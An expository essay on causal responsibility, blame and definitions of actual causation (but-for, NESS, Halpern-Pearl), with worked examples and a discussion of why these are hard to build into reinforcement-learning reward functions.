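# Causal responsibility and blame for outcomes, and why they are hard to write into a reward function

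## What it means to be responsible for an outcome

Responsibility for an outcome is a relation between an agent and something that happened. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists use the word for several such relations, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not in the others.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use a medical case to separate causing an outcome from being to blame for it. A doctor treats a patient with a drug, and the patient dies because the drug has a dangerous side effect in people with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but perhaps the doctor is not to blame if he had no idea of the side effect. A lawyer might reply that the side effect is in the medical literature, so the doctor should have known of it and checked the patient's blood pressure first. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calculates the doctor's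 degree of blame under both positions. It is zero given what he actually believed and quite high given what he would have believed after the check, even though the treatment caused the death in both calculations.

A person can also be responsible for damage without being to blame for it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, gives the example of a driver who steers into a parked car because a small boy has run into the road and there is no other way to miss him. The driver damaged the car intentionally and has to answer to its owner for that. But avoiding the boy was a good reason to hit the car, so the owner has no grounds for blame.

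### Kinds of responsibility

The usual way of sorting these senses comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1968 told a story about a drunken sea captain, reprinted in Johnson's encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he insisted that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane. One court found him criminally responsible for negligence, another found him legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

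Responsibility by role consists of the tasks and duties that attach to a position, and it mostly concerns what the holder must do in the future. A person can have it without causing anything. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives the examples of a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, who is responsible for how a child behaves. Roles also help to explain why some omissions count. In Johnson's example, a bank's night guard forgets to check a door and a burglar walks in. Many other people also failed to check the door, but checking it was the guard's job.

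Causal responsibility is the most general kind, and both people and things like storms can have it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) count an actor as causally responsible if it is a cause of the outcome, even if it is not the only cause or the main one. This doesn't settle whether the actor behaved well or badly. For example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign is causally responsible for the crash but may not be blameworthy at all.

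Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* ties it to powers and capacities that normal adults may have and very young children lack, so a young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. The same can be true of an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows. On Beckers's account, blameworthiness requires responsibility and also depends on how bad the outcome was, whether it prevented something worse, and what the person would have had to give up to act differently. Formal work often measures blameworthiness as a degree between 0 and 1.

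Writers draw the line between moral responsibility and blame in different places. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes answerability, which is having to explain what one did, from liability, which is being open to blame if the explanation fails. Someone who breaks a vase by pure accident is still responsible in the first sense, because they owe the owner an explanation. The article also describes a more common usage, in which such an accident means the person is not morally responsible at all.

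In English law, liability can be narrower or wider than moral responsibility. A guest who carelessly breaks a vase is morally responsible for it but not guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. But under a drugs Act of 1964, a person who reasonably believed that the powder in his pocket was baking powder was guilty of possession if it turned out to be a prohibited drug. Lawyers call this strict liability. Its defenders argue that proving what people knew is slow and often fails, so a law that requires such proof deters less. Vicarious liability goes further. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that it can fall on someone who made no causal contribution.

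### Control, causing and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility for outcomes share three conditions. In Beckers's version, an agent who performs an action is responsible for an outcome if

- the agent had control over the action,
- the action caused the outcome, and
- the agent believed that some other action would have let them avoid being responsible for it.

A person's actions can contribute to an outcome even when the person lacks control or knowledge. Suppose a visitor walking down a hall knocks over a valuable Ming vase. If a child had just run into him and sent him stumbling, he lacked control. If the owner had just put the vase behind a closed door, and the visitor knocked it over by opening the door, he lacked knowledge. In both cases, his movements contributed to the breakage.

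Beckers points out that the third condition is circular, because it uses responsibility to define responsibility. Anyone who wants to use the condition has to replace that term with something else, such as a belief that the other action would not have led to the outcome. A weaker option is a belief that the other action would not have *caused* the outcome, even if it came about some other way.

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees set slightly different conditions for responsibility, which *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) lists as agency, a causal relation, and a reasonable opportunity to have done otherwise. The paper applies these to a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. If the brakes had failed and there were barriers on both sides of the road, the driving software could not have avoided the collision, and holding it responsible would be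 unjustified. If a building hid the pedestrian, ignorance may excuse the software, though perhaps not if it could have obtained information from a roadside camera or another car about what was behind the building.

Researchers disagree about whether software can be responsible in this sense. Beckers sets a low bar for the control condition, so that a program controls any action that results from its correct operation. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do, and so can bear only causal responsibility and responsibility for assigned tasks. The dispute matters a good deal for courts but less for training, because a designer can penalise a machine for only those outcomes that meet the three conditions without deciding whether the machine deserves blame.

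One old philosophical view holds that people are in much the same position. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward so that the punishment or reward has its intended effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the well-known objection that, in exceptional cases, such a view could justify treating people as blameworthy when everyone knows they are innocent.

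### Structural causal models

The causal condition and the knowledge condition both involve claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A structural causal model is a tool for working out whether such a claim is true.

The model consists of equations and variables that represent features of the situation. *Exogenous* variables represent background conditions, and their values come from outside the model. Every other variable is *endogenous* and has one equation, which determines its value from the values of the other variables. A *context* is a complete setting of the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, the context determines exactly one value for each endogenous variable, which can be found by solving the equations in order.

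Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, set this out using the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Let A be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if not. Let O₁ be 1 if the five die, and O₂ be 1 if the man on the side track dies. The equations are

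O₁ = 1 − A

O₂ = A

An exogenous variable, say U, covers whatever leads the bystander to pull or not to pull, so A = U.

In the context U = 0, A = 0, so O₁ = 1 and O₂ = 0, and the five die. To find out what would have happened if the bystander had pulled the lever, we perform an *intervention*, which means replacing the equation for A with A = 1, leaving the context and the other equations alone, and solving again. This gives O₁ = 0 and O₂ = 1, so in this model and context the five would have lived and the one man would have died.

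The equations run in one direction only. Under ordinary algebra, O₁ = 0 in the first equation would imply A = 1, but intervening to set O₁ to 0 does not change A. If someone cuts the five loose in time, O₁ becomes 0 while A remains 0, and the man on the side track is unharmed.

A model also represents how an act leads to its outcomes. In a variant known as the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Pulling the lever still kills one and saves five, so the two equations above still give the right totals. But the five now survive *because* the trolley hits the man, which O₁ = 1 − O₂ describes better. The two models give different results if the lever is pulled with the man safely off the track, since the five live in the original case but die in the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically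 judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop. So moral judgement can depend on causal structure even when the actual deaths are the same.

The modeller has to choose the variables, and Chockler and Halpern remark that this can be harder than writing the equations. The agent may be unsure of both the equations and the context. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent that uncertainty by probabilities over pairs of a model and a context, fixed before the agent acts. They call these probabilities, together with the agent's preferences, the agent's epistemic state. In the doctor's case, let D be 1 if he gives the drug and H be 1 if the patient has high blood pressure, with death = D × H. A doctor who has never heard of the side effect does not know the equation, while one who has heard of it but skips the blood pressure check does not know the context. If a doctor assigns zero probability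 to every model in which the drug kills, then by his own probabilities the patient was no more likely to die with the drug than without it.

The simplest use of such a model is the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test gives the wrong answer often enough that definitions of actual cause, meaning what caused a particular outcome on one occasion, need more than a single intervention.

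### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a machine by trial and error. The learner, which the field calls an agent, interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R returns a number for the step. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the expected value of the sum

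R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

where T is the last step. It is an expected value because chance plays a part in what happens. For tasks with no natural end, designers usually shrink each reward by a constant factor for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite. Since the total is what counts, an agent can learn to take a loss now for the sake of a larger gain later.

The trolley problem can be written as a very short task of this kind. With a reward of −1 for each death, leaving the lever alone yields −5 and pulling it yields −1, so training favours pulling it. The rewards are the same in the loop version of the problem.

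According to Murphy, most of the literature assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, R(s, a), or on the latest transition, R(s, a, s′). If two different histories lead to the same state, and the agent then takes the same action with the same result, the reward is the same. Murphy thinks that reward functions will in general need to depend on more of the past. For example, an agent playing the video game Minecraft might have the goal of shearing a sheep to get wool, and a single moment of play may not show whether it has done so. One group of researchers therefore trained a reward model that scores how well a series of recent frames matches the written goal. A designer can also keep the form R(s, a) and include a record of the past in the state, but the reward can then reflect only the parts of the past that the record captures.

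*Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different text with the same main title, treats R(s, a) and R(s, a, s′) as interchangeable. They are interchangeable for finding the best policy, because one can replace the rewards for the possible results with their average. But they differ as judgments of what an agent did. Suppose a drug kills one patient in a hundred, and the penalty for a death is 100 points. If the reward depends on the transition, the doctor whose patient dies loses 100 points, and the ninety-nine others who gave the same drug lose none. If it depends only on the state and action, each doctor loses one point.

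Neither version distinguishes a doctor who could not have known of the danger from one who should have, unless the state includes what each had reason to believe. In that respect, an ordinary penalty for bad outcomes resembles strict liability. To do better, the designer would have to add the counterfactuals and beliefs that the three conditions depend on, which a bare description of the situation does not contain. What must a reward function be able to compute to reward or penalise an agent only for its own doing?

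## When an act is a cause of an outcome

To penalise an agent only for its own doing, a reward function needs a test of whether the agent's act caused the outcome. The simplest is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote of cause and effect in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The test is perhaps the most widely used in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

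The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on this idea in 1973. It is hard to say what would have happened in a situation that never arose, so Lewis used possible worlds, or complete ways that things could have gone. Suppose someone drops a lit match and a forest burns. The fire depends on the match if the forest survives in the worlds most like ours except that nobody drops the match. In a structural causal model, an intervention changes the act, and the solution of the changed model describes the closest world in which the act was different.

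### Where the but-for test fails

The test goes wrong when two causes each suffice. In an example that Beckers takes from Braham and van Hees, two assassins shoot the same victim, and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. Let V be 1 if the victim dies, and let A₁ and A₂ be 1 if the first and second assassins shoot. Then

V = A₁ ∨ A₂

where ∨ means "or". If either assassin had held fire, the other's bullet would still have killed. So neither shot passes the test, and the victim has died of gunshot wounds that nobody caused. The two assassins taken together do pass, since the victim would have lived if both had held fire. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, reports a general result of this kind: a group of agents is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it. But this gives no answer about either assassin alone.

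Cases like this are called overdetermination. Preemption is harder, because only one of the two candidates is a cause and the test cannot identify it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses the example of a trainee assassin whose supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots and the victim dies. The supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not, so the death does not depend on the trainee's shot, yet the trainee plainly killed the victim.

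Lewis could handle the trainee case by counting an act as a cause if a chain of dependence links it to the outcome. Once the bullet is in the air, the supervisor has already held her fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the trainee's shot. But this doesn't work for the most discussed example in the field, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later. His rock is still in the air when Suzy's hits, so the shattering never depends on Suzy's rock.

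The chain rule can also count an act as a cause when intuitively it isn't one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes a patient with a nonfatal disease. One dose of medicine cures it, but two doses kill. Monday's doctor gives a dose, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Monday's dose caused the lack of a dose on Tuesday, which caused the patient to be alive on Wednesday. By the chain rule, Monday's dose caused the patient to be alive. But the patient would have been alive without it, because Tuesday's doctor would have given the only dose.

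### How courts respond

Courts have long known that the but-for test is not enough. In *March v Stramare* (1991), decided by the High Court of Australia, a truck stood in the middle of a road at night with its hazard lights on while the driver unloaded it. A drunk man drove into the back of it and sued for his injuries. The parked truck and the man's drunkenness were each necessary for the collision. The court held that the careless parking was a cause despite the man's negligence, and restored a division that put 70% of the responsibility on the drunk man. A majority of the judges treated the but-for test as a useful guide but not the only one, and held that causation is partly a matter of common sense.

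The test also counts too many things as causes. A forest fire would not have happened without oxygen, or without the arsonist's birth. So after asking whether an act was a cause in fact, courts ask whether it was close enough to the injury to justify liability, which American lawyers call the question of proximate cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that lawyers answer this largely with distinctions that people draw in everyday life. People distinguish causes from mere conditions, such as the oxygen, and they treat some later events as breaking the connection between an act and its result.

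*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* illustrates such intervening events with a story based on a 1910 Kentucky case. Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law counts Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. In both versions, the fire would not have happened without the spill, so the but-for test gives the same answer.

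A judge can work with this, but "common sense" is not a procedure anyone could program. It is also hard to tell how much of the legal answer is about causation and how much is about who ought to pay. The definitions that follow are attempts to decide causation by rule.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright, building on Hart and Honoré, proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act was a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and together suffice for the outcome, and the set no longer suffices once the act is removed.

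The NESS test counts both assassins' shots as causes. A set containing only the first shot is sufficient for the death, and removing the shot leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient. The same is true of the second shot. Unlike the but-for test, the NESS test ignores whatever else would have caused the outcome.

The test's weak point is its use of "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* examines one of Wright's own examples, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can act. Together, the poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, but the drinking alone does not, so the test would count the poisoning as a cause. Wright replied that the set must also include a third condition, that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, and that this condition was false. The article objects that the first two conditions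 guarantee her death whether or not the third holds, because if she was not alive when the poison took effect, she was already dead. And if the third condition belongs in the set, perhaps her lack of immunity and the absence of an antidote do too. The article concludes that a formal version of the test would need something like structural equations.

Beckers's 2020 paper uses structural equations to define a NESS cause (a necessary element of a sufficient set). Wright is sceptical of structural equations, but Beckers points out that they can serve as what Wright calls causal laws, which also run in only one direction. A set of conditions is sufficient for a variable to take some value if the variable's equation gives that value however the remaining variables are set. A condition is a direct cause if it actually held and is a necessary element of such a set. A condition is a NESS cause if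 a chain of direct causes leads from it to the outcome.

To apply this to Suzy and Billy, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The second equation represents the fact that Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's has not already done so. When both throw, ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

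Suzy's throw is sufficient for her rock to hit the bottle, and that hit is sufficient by itself to shatter it, so a chain runs from her throw to the shattering. Billy's throw could break the bottle only if his rock hit it (BH = 1), which did not happen, so his throw is not a cause. By the same reasoning, Claire's act is not a cause if the model includes a variable for whether the poison took effect.

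But suppose that Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing directly causes her rock not to hit. Billy's throw is not sufficient on its own for his rock to hit, but it is sufficient together with Suzy's rock not hitting. Since Billy's hit breaks the bottle, the NESS test counts Suzy's not throwing as a cause of the shattering, even though the bottle would also have shattered if she had thrown. Beckers calls this result unacceptable.

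### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl started from the but-for test instead and tried to repair it. They published a definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. Under the modified definition, a set of events X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

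- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: there is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, such that if X took some different value x′ while W stayed at w, φ would not have happened. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

AC3 keeps out irrelevant details. Without it, dropping a match *and sneezing* would count as a cause of a fire. AC2 is the main condition. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition. According to *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025), the general idea is that A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B, conditional on something that is actually true.

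Here is how the definition applies to Suzy's throw.

1. Both ST = 1 and BS = 1 happened, so AC1 holds.
2. Take W to be BH. Its actual value is 0, because Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle.
3. Set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0. Then SH = 0, and BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. The bottle survives, so AC2 holds.
4. ST is a single event, so it has no smaller part to consider and AC3 holds.

Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw is not, because the same argument would require setting BT to 0 and holding SH at 0, but SH was actually 1 and AC2 allows only actual values. If Billy doesn't throw and any of the other variables are held at their actual values, Suzy's rock still hits and BS stays at 1.

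Halpern and Pass use a loan example to defend holding BH at 0, which can seem arbitrary because Billy's rock would have hit if Suzy had not thrown. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. One can test whether gender made a difference through salary alone by changing the gender in the model while holding the perceived reliability at its actual value. Holding BH fixed likewise isolates the path by which Suzy's throw broke the bottle. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still uses Suzy and Billy as its standard example and gives the same analysis.

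The older versions of AC2 were more permissive because they also allowed W to take values it never had. One could show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy did not throw. Both versions needed an extra clause to stop the same argument from making Billy's throw a cause, and people kept finding cases where the clause failed. For example, if candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the votes for B are not causes of A's victory. But if there is also a candidate C who gets no votes, the older versions count the votes for B as causes, because one can suppose that eight of A's voters had switched to C. The modified definition avoids this.

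The definition's strictness has a drawback in the case of the two assassins, where neither shot satisfies AC2 alone because the other assassin's shot has to stay at its actual value. The cause is the pair of shots, and each shot is only *part* of a cause. Halpern is not troubled by this, because parts of causes often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. The distinction can even be useful, since it separates a fire that needed both a lit match and lightning, where each is a full cause, from a fire that either would have started alone, where each is only part of one.

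### Choosing the variables

Suzy's throw is the sole cause only in the finer model, which includes SH and BH. Chockler and Halpern start with a coarser model that leaves them out and has the single equation BS = ST ∨ BT. This is the same equation as for the two assassins, so any definition that uses only equations and values must treat Suzy and Billy alike. Under the original and updated definitions, both throws are causes. Under the modified definition, the two throws together are the cause and each is part of it.

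That is reasonable up to a point, because the coarse model cannot distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together. To single out one candidate in a case of preemption, the model needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate caused the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* compares this to a trial in which two people fired at the victim, and a lawyer shows that the fatal bullet entered from the left, where only one of them was standing. A modeller could also replace BS with a variable that records whose rock broke the bottle, but the article says that this "borders on cheating", since it writes the answer into the model.

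Adding a variable to a model can change which events count as causes, even when the events seem symmetrical. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. With the equation "fire = lightning ∨ match", the two are parts of a joint cause. Suppose we add a variable B for "match without lightning" and change the equation to "fire = lightning ∨ B". Both models give a fire in the same circumstances. But B was actually 0, and holding it at 0 makes the fire depend on the lightning. The lightning is therefore the only cause in the new model, and the match is no longer part of a cause.

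Halpern regards this as a feature, because someone who includes B but no matching variable for "lightning without match" has shown an interest in whether the fire was due to lightning. But that model would presumably help the arsonist's defense, and nothing in AC1 to AC3 rules it out.

Whether an act is a cause also depends on the values that a variable can take. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

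| Amount needed to kill the fish | Verdict under the modified definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are each a cause |
| 80 kg | only A is a cause |
| 50 kg | A and B are jointly a cause |

In the 80-kilogram case, the older definitions agree about A, but whether they count B as a cause depends on how much A *could* have dumped. B is not a cause if A had to dump everything or nothing, but it is if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, because B's 60 would then have made the difference. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as contributing, and doubts that this should depend on the settings of A's equipment.

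*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* presents causation's dependence on a model as an advantage. After a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, most people would point to the drinking, a road engineer to the sharp bend, and a politician to the legal drinking age. Each may learn something useful from their own model. I think this is right for explanation, but I am less comfortable relying on such models for penalties, because whoever writes the model partly decides who is penalized.

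### The loaded gun

The story of the loaded gun, from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, led to the 2005 update. There are two ways for a prisoner to die. Either B fires a gun that A has loaded, or C loads a gun of his own and fires it:

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. Loading B's gun does not contribute to the death, but the original definition counts it as a cause because it lets us suppose that B had shot and C had not. The updated and modified definitions both correctly conclude that A's act is not a cause.

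In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers changes the example so that the problem returns. C now shoots exactly when B does not (C = ¬B). The actual events are the same as before, and A's loading still seems irrelevant to the death. However, A's loading and B's not shooting together satisfy AC2, because if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Neither satisfies AC2 alone, because C would still have shot if A had not loaded the gun, and the loaded gun would have killed the prisoner if B had shot. The pair is therefore minimal, so A's loading counts as part of a cause of the death even though the gun A loaded played no role in it.

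Beckers's alternative is the counterfactual NESS definition. It keeps the chains of the NESS test and adds a requirement that the act made a difference to how the outcome came about. An act is a cause if

- a chain of direct causes leads from the act to the outcome along some path of variables, and
- for some alternative to the act, no such chain would have led from that alternative to the same outcome along the same path, or along a shorter path made up of variables from it.

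A's loading fails at the first step because it could be a necessary element only of a set that includes B's shooting, and B did not shoot.

The requirement about paths also removes the odd result about Suzy. When she throws, the chain to the bottle runs through SH. If she had not thrown, the chain would have run through SH and BH. Since BH is not on the first path, her throw made a difference and is a cause. When she does not throw, the chain runs through SH and BH. If she had thrown, the chain would have used only SH, which is already on that path, so her not throwing is not a cause.

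Halpern's 2015 paper came before this objection, but its usual remedy, adding a variable for the mechanism, works here. Let H be 1 if B's bullet hits the prisoner, so that H = A ∧ B and D = H ∨ C. H was actually 0. If we hold it at 0 and make B shoot, then C = 0 and D = 0, so B's not shooting is now a cause by itself. The pair is therefore no longer minimal, and A's loading no longer counts as part of a cause. However, this remedy clears A only if the modeller thought to include the bullet. Beckers's definition clears A in both models, but it also depends on the choice of variables, because it counts B's not shooting as a cause only in the model with H.

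### Omissions and what is normal

Suppose a gardener fails to water some plants and they die. If a passing stranger had watered them, they would have lived. By the but-for test, the stranger's failure to water them caused their death just as much as the gardener's did, and so did everyone else's. The Halpern-Pearl and counterfactual NESS definitions have the same problem, because both count every but-for cause as a cause.

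A modeller can avoid this by leaving the stranger out of the model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* gives the example of a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to treat Billy and forgets. If the model has a variable only for that doctor, the other 99 cannot be causes, but only because the modeller ruled them out in advance.

The article's other solution is to rank possible worlds by how normal they are. A change to the act then shows causation only if the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. For the hospital, the ranking from most to least normal is:

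1. No doctor is assigned to Billy, and none treats him.
2. One doctor is assigned and treats him.
3. One doctor is assigned, and nobody treats him.
4. One doctor is assigned, and a different doctor treats him.

The third of these is what happened. The assigned doctor's omission is a cause because the world would have been more normal if that doctor had treated Billy. The other doctors' omissions are not causes, since the world would have been less normal if one of them had treated him. By the same reasoning, the gardener's omission is a cause and other people's are not.

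Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that causation has to involve more than equations. In a well-known example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard has put an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Yet the victim survives if there is no poison *or* there is an antidote, which is the same equation as for the forest fire with two sufficient causes, so a definition that uses only the equations has to treat the antidote like the lightning. A ranking of worlds by normality can distinguish the two cases, because the world that would show the antidote to be a cause contains a poisoning, and people do not normally poison coffee.

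In a variant, the assassin puts in the poison only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies. All three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition therefore count the bodyguard as a cause of the survival, although without the antidote there would have been no danger. If a reward function used this definition alone to credit harm prevention, it would reward an agent for neutralising hazards that the agent itself had triggered. Halpern again appeals to normality, since a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee without any antidote contradicts the story.

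Rankings can also represent the law on intervening acts, including the difference between a careless and a malicious Bob. But they give the modeller even more freedom. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* concedes, one can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world above every world that would support it. The article looks for constraints in how often things happen, in moral rules and in conventions. The law supplies others. When a seat belt breaks in a crash, for instance, a court may treat the belt as a cause if it fell short of the legal standard, and blame the force of the crash if the belt met the standard.

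Psychological experiments suggest that norms affect people's causal judgements, but this does not settle whether a definition of causation should depend on norms too. If the gardener's failure to water is a cause only because watering was the gardener's duty, then causal responsibility already contains a judgement about who did wrong. A definition could instead count the stranger's failure to water as a cause too, and leave duty to be considered only when assigning blame. This separates causation from blame, but it admits an enormous number of causes.

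Rankings also cause a problem for the modified definition. The only world that shows Suzy's throw to be a cause is one in which Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern remark that one might exclude such a world as unreasonable, because Billy's aim is perfect. Suzy's throw would still be a cause under the older definitions, which allow one to suppose that Billy had not thrown. The modified definition does not allow this, so if the ranking excludes Billy's miss, the two throws become a joint cause and Suzy's throw is no more a cause than Billy's.

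### Recent definitions

Work since 2025 has not settled which definition of actual causation is correct. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, stops testing definitions against intuitions and asks what causal claims are for. Beckers argues that they help people communicate and learn a causal model. Someone unsure of a model's details should also take seriously certain simpler versions of it, with some connections removed. On this account, an actual cause is an event on which the outcome depends in one of these simpler versions.

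In the Suzy and Billy example, the simplification cuts the link from Billy's hit to the bottle. Under the new equation, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits, but what happens if it doesn't hit is left open. Without Suzy's throw the bottle *might* have survived, so her throw is a cause. This definition gives almost the same verdicts as Beckers's earlier one, which is mildly encouraging because the two have such different starting points.

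Halpern and Pass extend the Halpern-Pearl definition beyond structural causal models. Their version can handle causes of the form "A or B" and causes that involve beliefs. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) argues that the but-for test works almost unmodified in a richer formal language for describing actions and their effects. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies the ideas to fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how failures of parts combine into the failure of a system. It sets out the original, updated and modified Halpern-Pearl definitions side by side.

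Others doubt that there is a single correct definition of actual causality. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) argues that none of the existing definitions should count as *the* definition, and notes that some philosophers favour having several. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

### The cost of checking

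The but-for test takes little computation. Given a model and a context, one changes the act and solves the equations again, once for each alternative. The Halpern-Pearl definition takes more, because one also has to find a suitable set of variables to hold fixed. Apart from the throw and the bottle, the example of Suzy and Billy has only three variables that could be held fixed, which makes eight possible sets. With 30 such variables, there would be more than a billion.

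Halpern proved in 2015 that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. Given the right set of variables to hold fixed, one can check it quickly, but no known method is guaranteed to find that set quickly in every large model. Joint causes are harder still, because one must also show that no smaller part would do. The original and updated definitions belong to even harder classes, because they also require checking that the outcome persists under many combinations of other changes.

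These are worst-case results, and a small or simple model may cause no trouble. They also assume that somebody has already supplied the equations and the actual values of the variables. For Suzy and Billy, those values include whose rock hit the bottle, which nobody can infer from just the two throws and the broken glass.

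## What blame requires beyond causing: knowledge, alternatives, cost and intention

Even a perfect definition of actual cause identifies only who caused an outcome. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews three psychological models of how people assign blame, by Weiner, by Shaver, and by Malle and colleagues. In Shaver's model, two people who caused similar outcomes may deserve different judgments because of what they knew, what they intended and how free they were.

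Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner divide moral responsibility into causation, a degree of blameworthiness, and intention. Their definitions of blameworthiness and intention work with almost any counterfactual account of causation. They keep the three separate because it is unclear how blameworthiness and intention should combine, so they do not give a single number for how responsible someone is.

### The degree of blameworthiness

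The definition compares an agent's act a with each alternative a′ that the agent could have chosen. Let Pr(φ | a) be the probability, judged before the act, that doing a would result in the outcome φ. The first ingredient is how much more likely the act made the outcome:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′))

If the alternative would have made the outcome just as likely or more so, δ is zero.

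The second ingredient is cost. The cost of an act, c(a), is the utility the agent can expect to lose through the act's effect on certain "action-cost variables", such as danger, effort or emotional strain. An alternative that would have cost the agent more reduces the blame:

db(a, a′) = δ(a, a′) × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N

Here N is a number greater than the cost of any available act. If the alternative costs no more than the act, the fraction is 1, so cost does not reduce db(a, a′). The agent's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the largest value of db(a, a′) over all alternatives a′.

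In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, but he did nothing and Tom died. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ = 1. The paper gives no figures for the costs, but suppose doing nothing costs 0 and dying costs 100. Then N must exceed 100, and Bob's degree of blameworthiness is (N − 100)/N.

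| N | Bob's degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|
| 101 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

Most people would not blame Bob, and a value of N just above 100 reproduces that judgment. As N grows, cost matters less, and at 10,000 Bob is almost as blameworthy as someone who could have saved Tom at no cost.

N can also change what Bob is to blame for. Suppose he could have phoned for help, at a cost of 1, with an 80% chance of saving Tom. Bob's degree of blame is then the larger of two figures, one for not phoning and one for not sacrificing himself. If N is 200, the figure for not phoning is 0.8 × 199/200, or about 0.80, and the figure for not sacrificing himself is 0.50, so he is mainly to blame for not phoning. If N is 1,000, the first figure is still about 0.80 but the second is 0.90, so he is mainly to blame for not sacrificing himself.

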